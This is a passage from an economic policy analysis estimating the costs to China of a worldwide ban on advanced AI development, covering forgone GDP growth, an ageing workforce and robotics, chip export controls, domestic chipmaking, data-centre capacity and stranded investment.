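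The ban would rule out this kind of growth. If China would otherwise have grown by 10% a year for a decade, and under the ban grew by 3.5%, its GDP would end up little more than half as large as it would have been. Even a 10% chance that China would otherwise have grown this fast adds nearly 5% of GDP to the expected loss, which is as much as most of the ordinary forecasts imply. A planner in Beijing who expects explosive growth should therefore worry about the ban far more than one who accepts Goldman Sachs's forecast. But the same planner would also have reason to take loss of control more seriously, because explosive growth and loss of control both depend on AI that can operate without people.

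### Productivity so far

AI has not yet had much visible effect on China's productivity figures. Peking University HSBC Business School's think tank (2026) put the digital economy at 34.4 trillion yuan in 2025, or 24.5% of GDP, up 9.1% in a year. In most industries, however, digital inputs replaced other inputs more than they raised total factor productivity. A company that replaces clerks with software that costs about as much, for example, enlarges the digital economy but barely raises its own productivity. The figures cover all digital technology, so AI might be raising productivity more than the average, but nobody has shown that it is.

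*Beijing's Plan to Unlock AI's Economic Potential* (Cheng and Xu, 2025) cites surveys in which AI had replaced workers mainly outside companies' core departments, which fits an early stage of adoption. Cheng and Xu, economists at ICBC International, the investment arm of a state-owned bank, expect the large gains to take time.

Most of these forecasters had a reason to prefer large numbers. PwC and Accenture sell advice on adopting AI, brokers' clients trade technology shares, and institutes under the industry ministry help promote the ministry's programme. Goldman Sachs also has clients to please, but it explained how China's jobs entered its estimate, cut its long-run figure when the details supported a lower one, and kept the result out of its main forecast. Its estimate of 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points is the best available starting point for the next few years.

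Weak demand could keep the gains below even that. Suppose AI lets a furniture factory make as many chairs with 90 workers as it used to make with 100. The economy gains if the other ten find work elsewhere or if the factory keeps them and sells more chairs. Both are difficult in China in 2026. According to the IMF's annual review, *People's Republic of China* (2026), housing investment fell from 12.3% of GDP in 2020 to 6.1% in 2025, producer prices had been falling for more than three years, and youth unemployment was 16.5% in December 2025. Goldman's economists warn that job losses from AI could worsen deflation in these conditions.

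EY's mid-year review of the Chinese economy (2026) reports that the broadest measure of prices stopped falling in the second quarter, after 12 quarters of decline. But retail sales grew only 1.3% in the first half of the year, and fixed investment fell 5.7%.

Price wars, which Chinese officials call "involution", affect who benefits from AI. If every carmaker uses the same AI to cut costs and then cuts prices to match its rivals, buyers get cheaper cars but the carmakers earn no more than before. That leaves companies with little money to invest in more AI.

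For now, property affects Chinese growth far more than AI does. Goldman Sachs' *China’s economy expected to grow in 2026 amid surging exports* puts the drag from the housing slump at about 2 points of growth in both 2024 and 2025, at least six times the boost the bank expects from AI by 2030. Weak demand limits what China can gain from both existing and future models, so China would forgo less in the early years of a ban, though this probably has little bearing on what it would forgo in the 2040s.

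### From growth rates to the cost of a ban

Small differences in growth compound. If China's GDP grew by 3.7% a year instead of 4%, it would be about 3% lower after ten years and about 6% lower after twenty. If it grew by 3% a year, it would be just over 9% lower after ten years and about 18% lower after twenty.

If the IMF's projections hold and growth stays at 3.4% after 2030, China's GDP in 2035 will be about 200 trillion yuan in 2025 prices. A 3% shortfall would be 6 trillion yuan a year, or over 4,000 yuan per person. Losses would be smaller in earlier years, and ten years of losses would total about 16% of one year's GDP.

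These figures overstate what China would lose under the ban, because they don't subtract the gains that AI developed before the ban would still deliver. The table shows the shortfall in GDP after ten years for different assumptions about the share of the gains that would remain.

| AI's addition to yearly growth without a ban | Frozen AI delivers none of it | Frozen AI delivers a third | Frozen AI delivers two-thirds |
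|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 3% | 2% | 1% |
| 0.8 points | 7% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 1 point | 9% | 6% | 3% |

Nobody has measured which column is right, but Goldman's adoption figures suggest that frozen AI would deliver most of the gain at first. If only about 30% of the possible adoption has happened by 2030, much of the growth in the early 2030s will come from firms using AI for the first time, and many of them could start with Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4 Pro. Frozen AI's share of the gain would fall later, as those firms ran out of new uses for old models. If AI adds 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points to annual growth, and frozen AI supplies between a third and two-thirds of that, China's GDP would be 1% to 5% lower after ten years under a ban than without one. The lower half of that range seems more likely, unless AI starts to automate research.

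A worldwide ban would also reduce Chinese exports, and sooner. According to Lu, exports of AI-related products rose 37% in the first four months of 2026, to 1.5 trillion yuan, and accounted for 44% of all export growth. Some of those products go into data centres that foreign companies are building to train larger models. Demand for inference would continue, but a sudden drop in orders would hurt an economy that already has trouble selling what it makes.

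Chinese officials told the IMF that average growth of 4.2% through 2035 would make China a "mid-level developed economy". The IMF's projections, extended at 3.4% after 2030, average a little under 3.7%, so reaching Beijing's target would take about half a point more growth a year. The officials also told the IMF that they expect innovation and technology to speed up productivity growth, and a ban would take away part of both.

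Other policies could supply the missing half point, at least for a while. The IMF's simulations suggest that stimulus and reform to encourage consumption would raise GDP by 2.3% by 2030, or nearly half a point a year. The IMF also calculates that China's industrial policy lowers productivity by 1.2%, according to Business Day's *IMF urges China to make ‘brave choices’* (2025). That is nearly twice the gain Acemoglu estimates for the United States from ten years of AI. But Chinese officials told the IMF that they would keep supporting new priority industries and that higher social spending would depend on economic development. A government that would rather reach its target through technology than through pensions and health care may value future AI more highly than these estimates suggest.

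## Robots and AI for an ageing population

China's workforce is shrinking, which gives Beijing a reason to want machines that can replace workers. China had 7.92 million births and 11.31 million deaths in 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026). The population fell by 3.39 million to 1.405 billion, and 23% of it was aged 60 or over. The working-age population, which China defines as ages 16 to 59, fell by 6.6 million, or about 0.8%, to 851 million, according to BOFIT's *China’s birth rate fell to a record low last year* (2026).

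China will have 400 million people over 60 by 2035, according to KSL's *China's population drops for fourth year as fewer babies born*. If the working-age population keeps falling by 0.8% a year, it will be about 785 million in 2035 and 700 million in 2050. That would leave about two people of working age for each person over 60 in 2035, down from 2.6. The United Nations' 2024 projections put the total population at roughly 1.26 billion in 2050. *China's birth rate drops to record low as economy hits target* (McCarthy and Liu, 2026) reports, from UN figures, that half of all Chinese people could be over 60 by 2100.

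Everyone who will turn 16 before 2041 has already been born, so the supply of new workers until then is known. China had 14.7 million births in 2019, according to BOFIT. Births fell to 10.62 million in 2021, 9.02 million in 2023 and 7.92 million in 2025, according to Global Times' *China records 7.92 million births in 2025 as birth rate declines* (2026). The number of people turning 16 will therefore fall by nearly half between 2035 and 2041, when a ban signed in 2026 could easily still be in force.

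### How fast output per worker must rise

An economy's output is the number of workers multiplied by what each produces. If the workforce changes by n a year and output per worker by p, then output grows by g, where:

1 + g = (1 + n) × (1 + p)

With a workforce shrinking 0.8% a year, China has to raise output per worker by about 4.8% a year (1.04 ÷ 0.992 − 1) to meet a growth goal of 4%.

China did better than that in 2025. The National Bureau of Statistics of China reports that output per worker rose 6.1% while GDP rose 5.0%, which implies that the number of people in work fell by about 1%. AI had barely begun to affect productivity, so most of the gain must have come from other sources. Such a gain will be harder to repeat as growth slows, but even the 3.4% growth the IMF projects for 2030 would require output per worker to rise 4.2%.

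Goldman Sachs estimates that AI will add 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points to China's growth by 2030. That would offset roughly a third of the drag from a workforce shrinking by 0.8% a year, but China would still need most of its productivity growth to come from other sources.

### Ageing and automation

Ageing countries tend to automate more. *Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021) argues that this is because robots mostly replace manual production workers, who tend to be young or middle-aged. When these workers become scarce, their wages rise and machines become worth buying. To use invented figures, a robot that costs 70,000 yuan a year is too expensive to replace a worker who earns 60,000, but it saves money once the wage reaches 80,000.

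They tested this on 60 countries. For each, they compared the increase in robots per thousand industrial workers from 1993 to 2014 with the expected change from 1990 to 2025 in the ratio of people over 55 to people aged 21 to 55. They included future ageing because a robot lasts about 12 years, so a company that buys one has to think ahead. Technology could also affect a country's age structure by changing who moves there for work, so they predicted ageing from birth rates between 1950 and 1985, which migration caused by later robots couldn't have affected. They found a similar pattern.

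A 10-percentage-point rise in the ageing ratio was associated with 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, a large effect given that the average increase over the whole period was about three. Ageing alone explained about 35% of the differences in robot adoption between countries.

Almost all of this automation happened before modern general-purpose AI existed, so an ageing country can automate a lot without frontier models. Acemoglu and Restrepo also found that ageing had no similar effect on the adoption of computers, so their result only weakly supports the idea that a shortage of workers will push Chinese offices to adopt chatbots.

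Ageing can't explain most of China's recent automation. China had 193 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, up 147% since 2020, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026). That is an increase of more than 11 robots per thousand employees in five years. Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate implies that ageing alone would produce such an increase only if the ageing ratio rose by about 70 points, while the faster-ageing half of countries averaged 30 points over 35 years. The two measures count workers somewhat differently, but not by enough to account for the gap. Government support and cheaper robots probably explain much of the rest. In Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), the federation's president, Jane Heffner, credits China's national robotics strategy.

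### Factory robots

China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 20% more than in 2024 and 59% of the world total, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Chinese manufacturers supplied 55% of them. Electronics factories installed 96,400, carmakers 78,900, and metal and machinery firms 78,700. Xinhua reports that the federation expects the Chinese market to grow 5% to 10% a year through 2029, partly because of labour shortages.

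Most of these machines need little AI. An engineer programs an arm to move along a fixed path, and the arm repeats it thousands of times a day. If parts arrive at slightly different angles, a camera and a small vision model find each part, and the controller adjusts the path. In *China’s real robot revolution is not about humanoids*, Wu describes thousands of robot arms on the carmaker BYD's assembly lines in Xi'an and an automated terminal at Shanghai's Yangshan port that runs on driverless vehicles and remote-controlled cranes. She points out that none of these systems requires general-purpose intelligence.

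The ban would affect almost none of this, since the MIRI draft encourages research on robots for specific tasks. China could also install many more robots. The International Federation of Robotics ranks it only 19th by robot density. Germany has 469 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, and South Korea has 1,066. China would need about 2.4 times as many robots to match Germany's density. Wu puts the number in operation two years earlier at more than 2 million, so even if no robot wore out, China would need at least eight years at the 2025 installation rate to reach the German level.

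Factories would still lose some improvements in robotics. The International Federation of Robotics expects advances in AI to widen the range of jobs robots can do and make them easier to program. A small workshop that changes products every week can't afford an engineer to reprogram a robot arm each time. A robot that could follow spoken instructions and work out its own movements would suit it much better, but the ban might not allow one.

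### Humanoid robots

Humanoid robots are meant to fill that gap. Factories and homes are built for people, so a human-shaped robot could in principle use their existing tools, stairs and workbenches. It would also need to cope with unfamiliar situations, where today's machines fail.

Reuters' *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026) describes a training centre in Liuzhou, in southern China, with more than 100 humanoids. Human trainers wear headsets and guide the robots through jobs such as packing noodles and sorting crates. Recordings of these sessions become training data. A novice trainer might need 300 attempts to produce one usable movement, and an experienced one needs about 50. Industry executives and researchers told Reuters that the hardware is excellent but that the robots lack the intelligence for general-purpose work.

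Companies can get good results from robots by giving them a narrow enough job. In Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), the sewing technology company Aitu claims a 97% success rate at separating pieces of fabric, for one type of product and one type of cloth, and expects a robot to pay for itself in about 18 months. Another company says its robot took as little as 12.9 seconds to tap holes in seat-belt parts, compared with about 18 for a worker. Aitu's general manager, Lou Lingtong, says the robots still can't run a whole production process without people.

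Outside such jobs, the results are much worse. Humanoids work at about 20% of human speed, according to TV Azteca's *Hacen Kung-fu pero fallan en las fábricas*, a summary of the Reuters investigation. Realtid's *Trots bakåtvolter och kung fu* reports that two humanoids at Xiaomi's car factory completed 90% of a task in three hours but needed human help with the rest. Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree, estimates that a breakthrough comparable to ChatGPT could take up to ten years. His estimate is fairly persuasive because he has a commercial reason to name an earlier date.

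The main obstacle is the vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. TV Azteca cites industry estimates that a capable one would need about 100 million hours of good training data, compared with the 500,000 hours available now.

As a rough calculation, suppose a robot model has 5 billion parameters and turns each second of recording into 500 tokens. Training once on today's 500,000 hours would take about 2.7×10²² FLOP, which the draft would allow with permission. Training on 100 million hours would take about 5×10²⁴ FLOP, or five times the compute cap. The assumptions are invented, and a smaller model or more compressed video could reduce the compute needed. Still, the calculation suggests that the cap might not limit training until companies had collected far more data, which could take years.

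The draft's rules on research could limit this work sooner. The technical body might well approve a large training run for a robot that only folds laundry. A robot that can learn any household job from a few demonstrations, the kind China would most like to have, would be much harder to approve.

### Robots for elder care

Elder care demands more general ability from robots than factory work does, because homes and bodies differ and a mistake can injure someone. The Ministry of Civil Affairs estimates that about 35 million elderly people in China have disabilities that require long-term care (Asia News Network, *Beijing facility successfully conducts robot trial of smart eldercare*, 2026). Registered care institutions had 722,000 employees at the end of 2025 (Porylo, *China Elderly Care Double-Digit Growth In 2025*). That is one employee for every 48 people who need care, so families must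 be providing most of it.

The government is running a pilot programme for care robots from 2025 to 2027. China Daily reports that trials must last at least six months and that a trial in family homes must place at least 200 robots with 200 families. The programme also covers community centres and nursing homes, and the robots' uses include companionship and care for people with disabilities or dementia, according to SMM's *Two departments* (2025). *Robotics, AI innovations put elderly care on fast track* (Zhou, Guo and Chen, 2025) reports that the two ministries in charge announced a list of pilot projects in September 2025. In January 2026 the civil affairs ministry called for widespread adoption of humanoid robots in elder care, according to the Belt and Road Portal.

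The care station that Asia News Network visited in Beijing shows what was possible in 2026. It opened in March with 43 robots and withdrew about ten for changes within weeks. The massage robots were fully booked, and one therapist could supervise three or four of them. Robots also cooked and delivered meals. The station removed a life-size humanoid modelled on a Song dynasty poet, which cost over 600,000 yuan, after a few days because hardly anyone used it.

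Older people most often asked for a robot that could provide close physical help. The company that supplies the station's machines said this kind had not yet been widely deployed and called the technology the "holy grail". Lifting a frail person out of bed means judging their weight, balance and pain from moment to moment. Under the ban, the massage robots, kitchen machines and exoskeletons that help people climb stairs would remain and could spread to thousands of other stations, but a robot that can safely bathe someone might arrive much later or never.

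It might not arrive soon without a ban either. In November 2025 the NDRC warned of a bubble in humanoid robots, with more than 150 companies making very similar products, Fortune (2025) reported. Goldman Sachs had warned that companies were expanding production without orders to match, according to AFP's *China says humanoid robot buzz carries bubble risk* (2025). Companies have kept expanding, and Chinese officials expect more than 100,000 humanoids to be built in 2026, Reuters reports, after about 20,000 were shipped worldwide in 2025. But most orders are still for one or two robots, according to a consultant quoted by Realtid. State bodies are a major source of demand, and spent over $230 million on humanoids and related systems in the first half of 2026, up from $62 million a year earlier, according to TV Azteca.

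A ban could burst the bubble by removing the hope that the robots will soon get smarter, though investors would have suffered some of the resulting losses anyway. The 15th Five-Year Plan projects that humanoids will become commercial only towards 2030, according to the International Federation of Robotics, and on Wang's estimate the breakthrough could come as late as 2036. Losing humanoids would therefore harm China mostly in the late 2030s and the 2040s, when far fewer young people will be starting work.

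### Jobs lost to AI

Many people in China worry more about a shortage of jobs than a shortage of workers. Youth unemployment is high even though the working-age population is shrinking by millions a year.

Ageing appears to be removing workers faster than AI is removing jobs. If AI let employers produce the same output with 0.3% fewer workers each year, in line with Goldman's forecast for growth, it would remove about 2.2 million jobs a year, a third of the annual fall in the working-age population. AI would have to reduce the labour needed by almost 1% each year to match that fall.

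Language models are best at writing, programming and answering customers, which are jobs that graduates want, but the labour shortages are in places like garment factories, where, Lou told Xinhua, large numbers of workers retire or leave each year. A graduate who can't find office work is unlikely to take a sewing job instead.

The ban would do little to fix this mismatch and could make it worse. China would keep the models that already compete with graduates but lose the future robots that might replace retiring factory and care workers. But the ban would also prevent much stronger models from taking over office work entirely, which Beijing might welcome because unemployed graduates are a political problem as well as an economic one.

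The authorities have already tried to slow some dismissals. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities publicised the case of a man who lost his job collecting map data when his employer switched to AI. Chinese law lets an employer end a contract after a major change in circumstances, but arbitrators ruled the dismissal unlawful because adopting AI was the company's own choice. The labour ministry has also promised a policy on AI's effects on employment. Rulings like this protect only people who already have contracts, so they don't help graduates whom companies decide not to hire.

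### Other ways to cope with ageing

The most direct alternative to AI is for people to work longer, and China has already started on this. In 2025 it began raising the retirement age over 15 years, from 60 to 63 for men, from 55 to 58 for women in office jobs, and from 50 to 55 for women in manual work. China's National Bureau of Statistics counts about 100 million people aged 60 to 64, or 20 million for each year of age, so three more working years would affect around 60 million people. If half of them worked on instead of retiring, China would gain about 30 million workers over the 15 years, or 2 million a year, which is nearly a third of the annual decline. That is probably optimistic, because many people in the countryside already work past 60.

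Moving people out of farming could do more. Farming, forestry and fishing produced 6.7% of GDP in 2025. If they employ about a fifth of all workers, the average worker there produces less than a third as much as the average worker elsewhere. Moving 1% of the country's workers from farms to average non-farm jobs would then raise GDP by about 0.8%, enough to offset a year of workforce decline. Actual gains would be smaller, since many of the remaining farmers are old and would not easily get such jobs. The number of rural migrant workers grew only 0.5% in 2025. The household registration system, which limits migrants' access to city schools and health care, also discourages families from moving.

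Better education helps without any new policy, because the young people starting work have spent many more years at school than the workers who are retiring. China has so many unemployed graduates that more degrees alone wouldn't do much. Training in nursing or machine maintenance would be more useful.

Pensions can't create workers, but they determine whether old people can pay for help. To have one paid carer for every four of the 35 million people who need long-term care, China would have to hire about 8 million more carers, just over 1% of its workforce. At 80,000 yuan a year each, they would cost about 640 billion yuan, or less than 0.5% of GDP. China could afford this, and could do it without humanoid robots if the government were willing to pay and enough people wanted the work.

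These alternatives could make up for much of what China would lose in the first ten or fifteen years of a ban, but they would help less after that. The retirement reform will be complete by 2040, and moving farm workers into factories is a one-time gain. From 2041, when the children born in 2025 start to turn 16, China would have a much stronger reason to want the robots that the ban had prevented.

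## Investment in domestic chips and data centres

China has already spent heavily on the chips and data centres meant to produce better AI, though most of what that AI might do for the country lies in the future. The United States has also been trying for years to keep the best chips out of China, which gives China a reason to make its own that has little to do with growth or ageing.

### Self-reliance and American export controls

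Xi Jinping called for technological self-reliance well before AI became the main reason for it. In May 2018, weeks after an American ban on selling parts to the telecoms company ZTE had halted most of its business, he told China's leading scientists that the country couldn't get the most important technologies by asking for them or buying them. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, he applied the same idea to AI, calling for a concentrated effort on advanced chips and basic software so that China would control the whole system.

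US export controls had meanwhile supported his view. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and it tightened the rules a year later. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, says they aim to limit China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips critical for military advantage. *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024) describes a further round in December 2024, which added 140 organisations to a trade blacklist. In May 2025 the bureau warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's, risked breaking American law, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

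The policy then loosened for a while. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for the H200, an older but still powerful Nvidia chip, and its equivalents. Exports to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers, and the chips had to pass independent tests in the United States, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). By May the bureau had approved 879,868 chips for companies with Chinese ties, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

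Beijing kept out most of the US-approved Nvidia H200 chips. In November about 600,000 of them were sitting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Several big internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Nvidia stopped shipping the chips that month.

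This refusal is better evidence of Beijing's priorities than its speeches, because China was badly short of AI chips at the time. *全国500座智算中心* (2026), a column on the Chinese business site Huxiu, puts demand for Chinese-made AI chips at 4.2 million or more in 2026 and likely output at about 2.6 million. The chips in Hong Kong could have filled more than a third of that gap. Beijing may also have feared hidden tracking features or wanted something to bargain with, but it was clearly willing to accept less computing power now to gain an independent supply later.

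Chinese companies could also get advanced chips by renting them in data centres abroad. This was legal because the chips never entered China, and Huxiu credits it with helping Chinese frontier models keep advancing. In November 2026 Washington closed most of this route. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre, anywhere, that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s or H200s. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* quotes Tencent's president, Martin Lau, as saying the rule "sets everyone back in China".

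Tighter export controls reduce what China would lose under a ban. A company that can no longer rent Nvidia's newest chips in Malaysia will train weaker models with or without a treaty, so it would lose less by one. The controls probably also make Beijing less inclined to sign, since some in China already see calls for a slowdown as disguised export controls. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the November rule. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit says a bill in Congress to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment would probably be "a pretty big red line".

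### Chips from Huawei and SMIC

Huawei designs the Ascend chips and has them made by SMIC, China's leading foundry (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs). Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). It aimed to make about 750,000 of its newest model, the Ascend 950PR, which performs between Nvidia's H100 and H200. Huawei's rotating chairman Eric Xu claims that Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). His claim is plausible because Beijing is turning away Nvidia's chips.

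The 950PR is mainly for inference. Huawei planned a training version, the 950DT, for the end of 2026. Its next chip, the Ascend 960, should be ready in early 2027 with twice the performance, and the 970 and 980 should follow in 2028 and 2029, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). Peddie (2026) notes in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that the company brought forward the training version of the 960 by three quarters but admitted that it can't make enough chips to meet demand.

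Manufacturing is the bottleneck. Export controls prevent SMIC from buying the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, so it makes its "7-nanometre" chips with older machines that need more passes over each wafer, the silicon disc from which chips are cut. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC gets substantially fewer working chips per wafer than TSMC, the Taiwanese market leader. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, while TSMC takes about three for similar chips.

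Nobody outside SMIC seems to know how many advanced wafers it can make. Huxiu gives 70,000 7-nanometre wafers a month. Tom's Hardware gives 50,000 to 60,000 "or higher" for a much broader group of processes that includes older ones. Huxiu's figures are also hard to reconcile, because 2.6 million AI chips from 840,000 wafers a year would be only about three per wafer, and a wafer has room for dozens. Either most of the wafers go into other products, such as phone processors, or one of the numbers is wrong. SMIC reportedly aims to make 100,000 wafers a month at 7 and 5 nanometres, and half a million by 2030.

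An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Without fast memory, the processor spends much of its time waiting. Huawei has developed its own types of HBM with CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, but how quickly CXMT can produce competitive HBM in volume is an open question, according to Tom's Hardware. A memory shortage could hold back Ascend output even if SMIC solved its own problems.

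Independence from imported chips is expensive for China. In a July 2026 report, Goldman Sachs estimated that Chinese AI chips deliver only 10% to 30% as much computing per watt as imported ones, and that each unit of computing power costs two to four times as much to install (described in UDN's *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶*, 2026). Some Chinese developers may have trained on Nvidia's banned chips instead. The Indian Express cites a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open models suggesting that Nvidia's Blackwell chips were used.

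The state pays for much of China's effort to catch up in chips. The third phase of its national chip fund, registered in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan of capital, slightly more than the first two phases combined. The six largest state-owned banks put in about a third of it.

### Data centres, full and empty

According to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), China has more than 24 gigawatts of data centre capacity, second only to the United States, which will have 56 by the end of 2026. ByteDance, which owns TikTok and Doubao, uses about a fifth of China's capacity and rents nearly all of what it uses. State telecoms companies own a third of China's capacity.

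Private companies are driving the current growth. UDN, using the same research group's figures, reports that capital spending by ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu rose from about $35 billion in 2024 to over $50 billion in 2025 and should reach about $100 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure is about 0.5% of China's GDP. The companies have revised their budgets quickly. In December 2025 ByteDance planned to spend 160 billion yuan in 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's Tech Giants Race To Close AI Capex Gap With US Rivals* (2025), and by September 2026 Huxiu put the plan at 300 billion yuan or more.

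Some of these businesses now invest more cash than their operations generate. City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars* (2026) reports that Tencent spent 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and that its free cash flow (the cash left after investment) fell to minus 69 billion. Alibaba spent 50.5 billion and had a free cash flow of minus 34.5 billion. The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth* reports that it still plans to have more than 20 gigawatts of data centres worldwide by 2032.

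Under a policy called "Eastern Data, Western Compute", Beijing has designated eight national hubs for data centres, several in inland provinces with cheap land and power. National AI computing capacity reached 1,590 exaflops (1.59×10²¹ operations a second) at the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), and Huxiu gives 2,450 for June 2026. The research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur expect more than 10,000 by 2030, according to Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* (2026).

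Much of this capacity is idle. Huxiu reports that China has over 500 AI computing centres in use and nearly 400 more planned or under construction. In 2025 the working centres offered about 3.8 billion card-hours (one card-hour is one AI chip available for one hour), and customers used 1.4 billion, or 37%. In one new hall in western China, built for 100,000 Chinese chips, less than a fifth of the racks are filled. Yet Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, says his company has almost no idle chips.

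Huxiu blames the way Beijing judges local officials. Mayors can report money invested, racks installed and theoretical computing power, but customers care about price, reliability and whether their software runs. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) also finds that advanced chips are scarce while older and weaker ones sit underused, partly because of software problems. Zheng Zheng, a Shanghai computing executive, told an industry meeting that places with cheap power lack customers, while power is short where the customers are (*China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*, Yicai Global, 2026).

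### What would happen to each asset

| Asset | Under the ban | Other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Inference data centres | Keep running, under monitoring | None needed |
| Large training clusters | Lose their main purpose | Inference, post-training, approved narrow models |
| Underused local centres | Little change | Few customers with or without a ban |
| AI-chip production lines | Monitored, capped or shut | Processors for phones, computers and cars |
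| HBM production | Tied to permitted AI-chip output | Ordinary memory chips |
| Designs for faster Ascend chips | Research restricted | Engineers could move to other kinds of chip |

A training cluster can be converted to inference because the same chips can usually do both. The losses would come mostly from the cluster's network and location. A big training run needs a very fast and expensive network so that tens of thousands of chips can work as one machine. Inference needs much less networking. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte each it would fit on about 22 chips with 128 gigabytes of memory apiece. A 100,000-chip cluster could run thousands of separate copies, but most of the network connecting them would go unused. A remote site could also be too far from users for applications that need instant replies.

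China's inference needs are large enough to use many of these chips. An official at an industry ministry research institute expects inference to take 85% of the country's AI computing capacity, according to Pogled.info's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026). This second-hand forecast from a Bulgarian news site shouldn't carry much weight, but the daily volumes that Chinese chatbots already handle also suggest heavy demand for inference. The clusters companies built for training tend to have the scarcest advanced chips.

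Factories are harder to convert. SMIC's 7-nanometre lines already make phone processors for Huawei and could make more, along with processors for laptops, network equipment and driver-assistance systems. Each new product needs its own design and masks (the stencils for its circuits) and months of testing. Most chips in cars and industrial machines, which control things like windows and motors, use older and cheaper processes, so buyers would have little reason to pay for 7-nanometre versions. The ban would barely affect the factories that make these older chips.

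Phones wouldn't necessarily use up the spare capacity either, because their processors are small. If a wafer yielded 20 good AI chips or 300 good phone processors (invented figures), the wafers for 2.6 million AI chips would make 39 million phone processors. Chinese consumers buy around 280 million phones a year, so the market could in principle absorb that many. But most Chinese phone makers use faster processors made by TSMC and would switch only under pressure or at a steep discount.

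Much of CXMT's equipment would also remain useful, because the chips stacked in HBM are a form of the ordinary memory it sells for phones and computers. The machines that stack and connect those chips would be needed only for permitted AI chips.

The restriction on research into faster AI chips would do more lasting damage than any of this. Huawei might finish the Ascend 960 before a treaty took effect, but probably not the 970 and 980. It expects to narrow the gap with imported chips in computing per watt, and the ban would stop that work. The MIRI draft includes a presumption of approval for chip sales between members, so Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's existing chips instead. That would make inference cheaper but leave China dependent on an American supplier, which Beijing refused to accept when it left the H200s in Hong Kong.

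### Stranded investment

A stranded investment is money spent on an asset that a rule change makes unusable before it has paid for itself. The following example is illustrative. A company spends 100 billion yuan on a training cluster and expects it to last five years, so its accountants reduce the value by 20 billion a year. The ban takes effect after two years, when 60 billion of book value remains. If 60% of that can move to inference, the other 40%, or 24 billion yuan, is stranded. In general:

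stranded value = cost × (1 − age ÷ expected life) × (1 − share that can move)

If 85% could move, the company would lose 9 billion. If only 30% could, it would lose 42 billion.

The share that can move to inference depends on what everyone else does. If every large cluster switched in the same month, rents would fall, and a chip that still had work might earn too little to justify its book value. But the ban would also slow the chips' depreciation, because AI chips lose value quickly mainly when better ones replace them, and the ban would restrict work on better ones. Even now, old chips stay useful for longer than many people assume. *Сословное право доступа* (ServerNews, 2025) reports that Eddie Wu told investors in late 2025 that Alibaba was running three- to five-year-old chips at full capacity. Under a ban, a cluster planned to last five years might run for eight.

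The same method gives a rough figure for the four big internet companies. If their capital spending from 2024 to 2026 loses value evenly over five years, about 950 billion yuan would remain on their books at the end of 2026. If a third of that is for training, and 40% of that third can't be moved to other uses, about 130 billion yuan would be stranded, or less than 0.1% of a year's GDP. Writing off the full 950 billion would come to 0.7% of GDP. These figures leave out chip factories, local governments and smaller companies, and the one-third is a guess. Still, stranded investment looks small beside the 1% to 5% of GDP that China might forgo after ten years of slower growth.

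Beijing should not simply add what China has already spent on chips and data centres to the estimates of lost growth. That money is gone whether or not China signs a ban, so a rational decision compares only future costs and benefits. Suppose a computing cluster would earn 50 billion yuan over the rest of its life without a ban and 36 billion with one. The ban would cost 14 billion yuan, regardless of how much the cluster cost to build. For the country, much of that 14 billion is the value of the future models the cluster would have trained, which the estimates of lost growth already include.

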